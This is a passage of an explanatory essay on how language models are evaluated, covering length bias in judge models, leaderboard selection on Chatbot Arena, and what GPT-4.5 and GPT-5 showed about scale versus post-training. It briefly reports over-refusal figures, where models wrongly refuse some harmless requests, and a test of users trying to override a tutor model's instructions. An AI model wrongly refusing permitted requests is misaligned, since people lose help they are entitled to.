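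| Model | Told to be concise | No instruction about length | Told to be detailed | No instruction, adjusted for length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% | 19.3% |

One sentence in the prompt could greatly raise or lower GPT-4 Turbo's win rate. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 to be concise, its win rate was 9.4%, about the same as the 9.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo with no such instruction. Asking for brevity doesn't remove any of GPT-4's knowledge, though a very short answer may leave out useful information.

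After the adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation between the scores and Arena voters' rankings of 38 models also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that the unadjusted judge favored long answers even more than people do.

### Choosing which score to publish

By 2024, a high Arena rank had become valuable to AI companies, so they had a reason to aim for it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about two million votes and found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model before publishing a score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The paper discloses that several of its researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

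Testing many versions raises the best score even if they are all equally good. An Arena score is partly luck, because it depends on who happens to vote and what they ask. Suppose the luck has a standard deviation of 10 points, which is about right for a score with a 95% margin of 20 points. The best of 27 identical models would then score, on average, about 20 points above its true rating.

Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059.

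The site's operators, by then called LMArena, rejected much of the criticism. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical models' scores have overlapping margins of error, as expected. It estimates that testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as people cast new votes on the published model. This is compatible with the calculation above, because more votes reduce the effect of luck on a score.

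The two sides disagreed most about a simulation. Singh and colleagues put the benefit at about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that these numbers depend on how much the simulated models vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. That objection seems right, and results from the real Arena are better evidence.

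LMArena also said that every company could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that its policy on testing had been public since March 2024. It promised to mark a published model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than 10 versions at once.

When versions really differ, the best one may deserve its higher score, and LMArena argued that helping companies find their best model is good. But the version Arena voters prefer may not be the best for other purposes. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The model won 23.5% of comparisons with no Arena data in the mixture and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of it. Its MMLU score fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

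LMArena replied, fairly, that a language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that the model would do better with Arena voters. But 7.3% of the Arena prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month, so a company with recent Arena data has a good idea of what voters will ask.

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached a very high Arena rank, but Meta released a different version. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that the model on the leaderboard was the one people could use.

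None of this can explain GPT-4's early lead over GPT-3.5. OpenAI released GPT-4 before the Arena had collected enough votes to publish a ranking, so it couldn't have chosen the launch version by its Arena score. Selection is a more serious concern when comparing the original GPT-4 with models from 2024 and 2025.

Such comparisons also cover different periods. The share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and models that had left the Arena by then got no votes on the newer mix of prompts. Voters may also have changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses models that stayed the same for many months to study how people's standards have risen.

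### How closely ratings and benchmarks agree

Benchmarks also have faults, including leaked questions and strict format rules, and few cover the open-ended requests that people make of chatbots. If ratings and benchmarks still tend to agree, both probably reflect real differences in model quality.

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura et al., 2025) compares human ratings with benchmark scores for four sizes of Llama 2 Chat, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. More than 2,000 people compared the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5 on about 11,000 single prompts and 2,000 longer conversations. The researchers also ran the models on 160 benchmarks.

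Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings. The main exceptions were safety and prompts designed to bring out harmful or dishonest answers, where models with higher benchmark scores tended to get lower ratings. Ratings for help with language and for open questions were unrelated to most benchmarks.

The study covered only four models, and two unrelated measures of four models would have a correlation above 0.8 about one time in ten. All four models came from the same family and differed mainly in size. The study therefore shows that ratings and benchmarks can rise together when the base model improves, but it provides little evidence about what happens when only the post-training changes.

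*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested that case. The researchers gave ten AI agents the same 30-billion-parameter base model from Nvidia and six days to post-train it. The agents chose their own data and methods. People then compared the ten models in blind votes, and the researchers ran the models on 20 benchmarks.

Models that made more progress on the benchmarks generally got higher human ratings, with a correlation of 0.73. The agreement was closest for a benchmark of realistic chat requests judged by a language model (0.95). Scores on competition maths didn't follow the ratings at all, and voters ranked the model with the best AIME score eighth out of ten. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner.

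The agents then got the votes on their own models and three more days of training. Eight of the ten models improved in the ratings relative to Nvidia's own post-trained version, even after the researchers controlled for style. Benchmark scores changed little, and models that gained more in the ratings didn't tend to gain more on benchmarks (the correlation was −0.19).

A model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most in ratings. It went from 207 points behind Nvidia's version to 35 points behind, while its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Some of that gain is probably real, since 61 tokens is only a few sentences and often too short to be useful. Another model fell 18 points on the researchers' measure of benchmark progress, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format the scoring programs expected.

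With only ten models, the −0.19 could easily be chance, and a moderate positive relationship remains possible. But the experiment clearly shows that post-training on human feedback can improve ratings while barely changing benchmark scores. RLHF also barely changed GPT-4's exam results.

Evidence from larger groups of models is mixed. Fradkin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between 106 models' scores on a benchmark index and the average accuracy of their Arena answers. This correlation is with accuracy on everyday prompts, and accuracy is only part of what voters like.

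Tests that use a language model as judge don't always match human votes either. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared rankings from such a test with the Arena's and found an average Kendall's tau of 0.48, which means that the two rankings put about 74% of pairs of models in the same order. Tau usually gives lower numbers than the measure behind Dubois's 0.98. Agreement also depends on which models are compared, because it is much easier to agree that GPT-4 is better than a weak 7-billion-parameter model than to agree on the order of several good ones. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that language models' preferences didn't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

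### How much of GPT-4's lead could be bias?

The AlpacaEval results allow a rough estimate of how much GPT-4's lead depended on the length of its answers. The table converts the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo into Elo points, using the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Comparison | Lead in Elo points | Lead adjusted for length |
| --- | --- | --- |
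| GPT-4 (March) over GPT-3.5 Turbo | 179 | 143 |
| GPT-4 (June) over GPT-3.5 Turbo | 107 | 103 |
| GPT-4 Turbo over GPT-4 (March) | 219 | 105 |

Answer length explains about a fifth of the March version of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost none of the June version's lead. This difference fits the fact that the March version's answers were about 20% longer than the June version's.

The estimate depends on the judge. When Dubois and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large instead of GPT-4 Turbo, the adjusted lead of GPT-4's June version over GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 103 points to about 44. GPT-4 Turbo may have rated answers like its own more highly, but GPT-4 still led with all three judges.

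Other biases could have made GPT-4's lead in the ratings too small. Suppose raters notice one factual error in five, roughly as Hosking's crowd workers did when the models had no special instructions. If one model makes errors in 40% of its answers and another in 20%, raters see errors in only 8% and 4%, which gives them little reason to prefer the more accurate model. GPT-4 was 19 percentage points more accurate than GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's factual tests, but ordinary users probably noticed only part of that improvement.

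The way the Arena calculates scores may also have hidden some of GPT-4's lead. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that the Arena's overall ranking is reliable, but that one score per model doesn't predict votes between related models well. Related models may tend to do well or badly on the same prompts. If so, the prompt's effect partly cancels out when they are compared directly, and the better model wins more often than the scores imply. This could be one reason GPT-4 won 79% of its early matches against GPT-3.5-turbo when their scores implied 66%. However, the evidence comes mostly from different versions or sizes of the same model, which are more closely related than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

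Rater bias can't explain GPT-4's lead on multiple-choice benchmarks, because nobody's taste affects the score.

Bias is a bigger problem for claims about how much post-training improved GPT-4 after its launch. GPT-4 Turbo's lead over the March version falls by more than half when the answers are the same length. Schulman credited most of GPT-4's later rise of about a hundred Elo points to post-training, but longer answers may account for some of it. GPT-4 Turbo moved up the Arena ranking when LMSYS controlled for style, but that change is relative to its 2024 rivals, whose ratings may have depended even more on style, rather than to the original GPT-4.

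## What did later OpenAI models show about scale and post-training?

Scale and post-training both kept improving OpenAI's models after GPT-4, but in different ways. GPT-4's ratings rose by about 100 Elo points in its first 14 months, mostly through post-training. GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4 and answered far more factual questions correctly than GPT-4o, but many users found the difference hard to see. GPT-5 then beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks, probably with less training compute.

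OpenAI changed several things in each of these releases and disclosed few of them, so none was a controlled experiment. The releases are still useful evidence because often either pre-training or post-training changed much more than the other.

### GPT-4 after its launch

The 100-point figure comes from Patel's May 2024 interview with Schulman, who attributed most of the rise to post-training. Schulman mentioned more and better data and changes in the kinds of judgement OpenAI asked people to make, and compared their combined effect to an increase in compute.

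"Most" allows for some contribution from pre-training. Later in the interview, Schulman said that OpenAI had made a lot of progress on human ratings through both pre-training and post-training, and that the two can partly substitute for each other if you measure quality with a single number.

Patel didn't specify which version of GPT-4 he meant, but it was probably GPT-4 Turbo. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) reports that Turbo's output cost $30 per million tokens, half the original's price. The lower price suggests that Turbo was cheaper to run and perhaps smaller. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the two had the same base model, so some of the 100 points may have come from new pre-training.

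OpenAI's base-model figures support Schulman's account, though. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives Pachocki's log-perplexity figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.90 for GPT-4o. By this measure, the base model improved a lot between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and very little between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, although OpenAI's change of tokenizer makes the second comparison less reliable. The large improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is a good reason not to apply Schulman's answer to that earlier gap.

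### Why later models were smaller

OpenAI's models also shrank. Erdil estimates that GPT-4o has around 200 billion parameters in total, compared with about 1.8 trillion for GPT-4.

The estimate is based on speed and price, since a smaller model is faster and cheaper to run. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo reached about 55 tokens a second at most. Erdil modelled the cost of running GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 an hour. GPT-4o's speed and price fitted a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size, though Erdil warns that this could easily be off by a factor of two.

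Open-weight models are firmer evidence because their sizes are public. By late 2024, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral Large 2 (123 billion) beat the original GPT-4 on an index of many benchmarks.

A smaller model doesn't necessarily use less training compute, so a drop in model size doesn't show that post-training had replaced scale. By the $6ND$ rule, a model with an eighth of the active parameters uses as much compute if it trains on eight times as much text. Erdil thinks companies moved toward smaller models trained on more text partly because demand for chatbots grew rapidly after GPT-4. When millions of people use a model, a company can save money by spending more to train a small one that is cheap to run.

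Erdil's other reasons include distillation from larger models, training on model-generated text, and the Chinchilla finding that earlier models were too large for the amount of text they trained on. Most of these are improvements to pre-training. The smaller models therefore show that GPT-4's quality didn't require 1.8 trillion parameters, but they don't show how much of the difference post-training made up.

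### GPT-4.5 and a tenfold increase in compute

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February 2025, is the closest thing to a test of scale alone. Lockwood quotes someone who was apparently on the GPT-4.5 team as saying that each whole number in the GPT series stands for about 100 times more compute, so each half number stands for about 10 times more (10 × 10 = 100). The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was therefore nominally as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which was about eightfold by Epoch AI's estimates.

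Karpathy, who had early access, also put GPT-4.5's pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's. OpenAI never published the figure. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* reaches the same multiple by guessing that the model had five times the parameters and twice the data. The outside experts cited by Fortune (2025) guessed 4 or 5 trillion parameters, which is less than three times GPT-4's reported total. OpenAI's (2025) GPT-4.5 system card mentions a tenfold improvement over GPT-4 in computational efficiency, which is different from the amount of compute used.

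OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes GPT-4.5 as a step forward in scaling both pre-training and post-training. OpenAI used instruction tuning and RLHF similar to GPT-4o's, but added new techniques for training the model on data from smaller models. Scale probably changed more than post-training did.

The table compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. The figures are percentages of questions or tasks.

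| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| MMMLU (academic knowledge in many languages) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |

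GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test. The gain in factual knowledge is particularly good evidence for scale because GPT-4.5 didn't have newer information than GPT-4o. Willison notes that both models' training data ended in October 2023. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, accuracy rose from 28% to 78% and the rate of made-up answers fell from 52% to 19%.

Scale did much less for behaviour that depends on post-training. On OpenAI's standard test of harmful requests, GPT-4o gave a safe response 98% of the time and GPT-4.5 99%. Both answered 71% of the harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. GPT-4.5 was much better than GPT-4o at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, the model plays a maths tutor and the user tries to trick it into giving away the answer. GPT-4o scored 33% and GPT-4.5 scored 77%. But OpenAI had collected training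 examples of this kind of conflict.

OpenAI took roughly the opposite approach to GPT-4.5 with o3-mini, a small model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning on reasoning. It was far better than GPT-4.5 at competition maths, which GPT-4.5 still wasn't strong at after a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. But o3-mini was far worse at recalling facts, so its reasoning training didn't give it the knowledge of a large model. The comparison isn't entirely even, since o3-mini also uses extra compute to think before it answers.

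### Did people prefer GPT-4.5?

OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 63.2% of professional queries and about 57% of queries in the other two categories. If ties are ignored, those win rates correspond to leads of about 94 and 48 Elo points. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's blind test was 149 points.

GPT-4.5's opponent was a much-improved successor to GPT-4, however. Suppose GPT-4o was already 100 points above the original GPT-4. GPT-4.5's lead over the original would then have been

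$$100 + 48 = 148 \quad \text{to} \quad 100 + 94 = 194 \text{ points}$$

which implies a win rate of 70% to 75%. On that assumption, people would have preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4 at least as strongly as they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. This is only a rough calculation, because it adds Arena votes to the judgements of OpenAI's testers, who saw different prompts. It also means that more than half of the gain came before GPT-4.5, through the improvements that led to GPT-4o.

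Karpathy's informal poll was less favorable to GPT-4.5. He posted pairs of answers to five prompts and asked people on Twitter to choose between GPT-4.5 and an older model, which Willison identifies as GPT-4o. Voters preferred the older model on four of the five. Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* gives GPT-4.5's share of the vote on the first three prompts as 56%, 43% and 35%.

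Five prompts are far too few to rank two models. If the models were equally good, GPT-4.5 would lose at least four of the five about 19% of the time. More voters wouldn't help much, because they would all judge the same five pairs of answers. Karpathy himself worried that informal checks like this have small samples and leave too much room for confirmation bias.

Some of GPT-4.5's admirers blamed the voters' taste. That could be right, especially for poetry, but it is hard to test. In *On GPT-4.5*, Mowshowitz thought the model had better taste but sided with the voters on four of the five prompts. He also warned that "taste" can come to mean whatever people with taste prefer.

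Arena voters were more enthusiastic about GPT-4.5 than respondents to Karpathy's poll. Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* reports that GPT-4.5 ranked first in several categories after its release, although xAI's Grok-3 tied for first place overall. The Arena result deserves more weight than the poll because it covers many more prompts.

### Diminishing returns or a gain on trend?

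Many people took GPT-4.5 as a sign that scaling pre-training no longer brought worthwhile gains. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's prices. On Aider's coding benchmark, it scored 45%, nearly double GPT-4o's 23.1%, but the much cheaper o3-mini scored 60.4%. About six weeks after its launch, OpenAI announced it would withdraw the model.

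The blogger tmychow argued in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that GPT-4.5's gain was about what one should expect. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, ranging from 1 to 405 billion parameters. Their training methods probably didn't improve much in that time, so differences in their scores mostly reflect compute. A curve fitted to those scores predicted GPT-4.5's benchmark results fairly well, though GPT-4.5 may have done slightly better.

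tmychow also tried a version that allows for more efficient training. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, two years multiply the effect of a given amount of compute by 16, and a tenfold increase in compute becomes a 160-fold increase in "effective" compute. This gave similar results.

On this account, GPT-4.5 seemed disappointing because users hadn't moved to it straight from GPT-4, the way many had moved to GPT-4 straight from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4o and the first reasoning models had all come out in between.

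The Llama comparison is problematic because it uses models that have already been post-trained. A commenter on the post pointed out that post-training had become more effective between generations, and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks used. If so, GPT-4.5 could match the trend even if its pre-training fell short. Checking this would require the base models' scores.

I think the on-trend reading is still more plausible for benchmarks, mainly because factual knowledge improved so much. But the two readings are compatible. If each improvement of the same size takes ten times as much compute, a model can follow the trend exactly and still be poor value for money. By 2025, OpenAI had also found a cheaper way to improve its models.

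### GPT-5 and the shift towards post-training

The cheaper approach was to spend more on post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the main estimate of its effect. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first whole-numbered GPT model to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor.

Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Schulman told Patel the ratio was "pretty lopsided" and expected post-training to get more compute. Around September 2024, reinforcement learning for reasoning models let developers use much more compute productively in post-training. Epoch AI estimates that these methods can match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training.

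Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal overall performance on top of only $20 million of pre-training:

$$\frac{200 + 2}{20 + 2} \approx 9.2$$

so the final training run would cost about nine times less. The factor of ten is rough and varies from one benchmark to another.

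OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough suitable training data, while Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. Larger models also run more slowly during reinforcement learning, which makes every experiment more expensive. GPT-5 is therefore evidence that extra post-training was the better investment in 2025, but a larger base model might also have helped.

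OpenAI disclosed neither model's training compute, which weakens the comparison. Epoch AI also counts only the final training run, and OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose between the two models. If a larger model generated training data for GPT-5, part of that model's compute arguably belongs in GPT-5's total. GPT-5 is also a different kind of product. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a system that decides when to answer quickly and when to think longer, so some of its advantage comes from compute it uses while answering.

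GPT-5's base model is also uncertain. *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, an August 2026 article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, relays SemiAnalysis's view that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all rest on base models from the GPT-4o era. OpenAI has never confirmed this, but it would explain why GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pre-training loss despite large differences in capability. If SemiAnalysis is right, these models are the clearest case of post-training improving OpenAI's models while the base stayed much the same.

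### Post-training and pre-training in 2026

The post-training behind those gains is quite different from what OpenAI used on GPT-4. In 2023, post-training mainly taught models to write answers that people would rate highly. It now also includes large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and models learn to reason at length before responding.

Pachocki (2026) recalls in *An Alien Mind* that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that made OpenAI confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. GPT-4 had already been out for several months, so the success of reasoning training in o1, o3 and GPT-5 is weak evidence that post-training explains GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5.

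A strong base model may have been necessary for the newer methods to work. tmychow quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that models were scaled up because earlier ones "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". OpenAI similarly presented GPT-4.5 as a stronger foundation for future reasoning models. According to Raschka, pre-training supplies knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness (the software that connects a model to tools and files) lets the model apply it.

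Epoch AI expected the shift towards post-training to slow down because scaling it further would soon require much larger training budgets. By one estimate, compute for reasoning training can grow tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute after eight months. From then on, tripling post-training compute would roughly double total training compute, and tripling it again would require far more. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

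OpenAI's 2026 base models improved quickly. According to Cotra and Denain, log-perplexity began falling faster in about February 2026. Overfeed.news reports that OpenAI associated its models' first groundbreaking results in mathematics with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. That is 0.15 below GPT-4, while GPT-4 was 0.08 below GPT-3.5. OpenAI noted that reasoning at length doesn't lower a model's log-perplexity, so longer thinking can't account for the improvement.

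These figures don't show how OpenAI now divides its compute. A larger training run or more efficient training can each lower the loss, and a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks efficiency accounts for a very large part of recent progress. There is some evidence of larger runs too. In a July 2026 memo, SemiAnalysis told clients that OpenAI had overcome its problems with pre-training and was working on a much larger model, code-named Doug.
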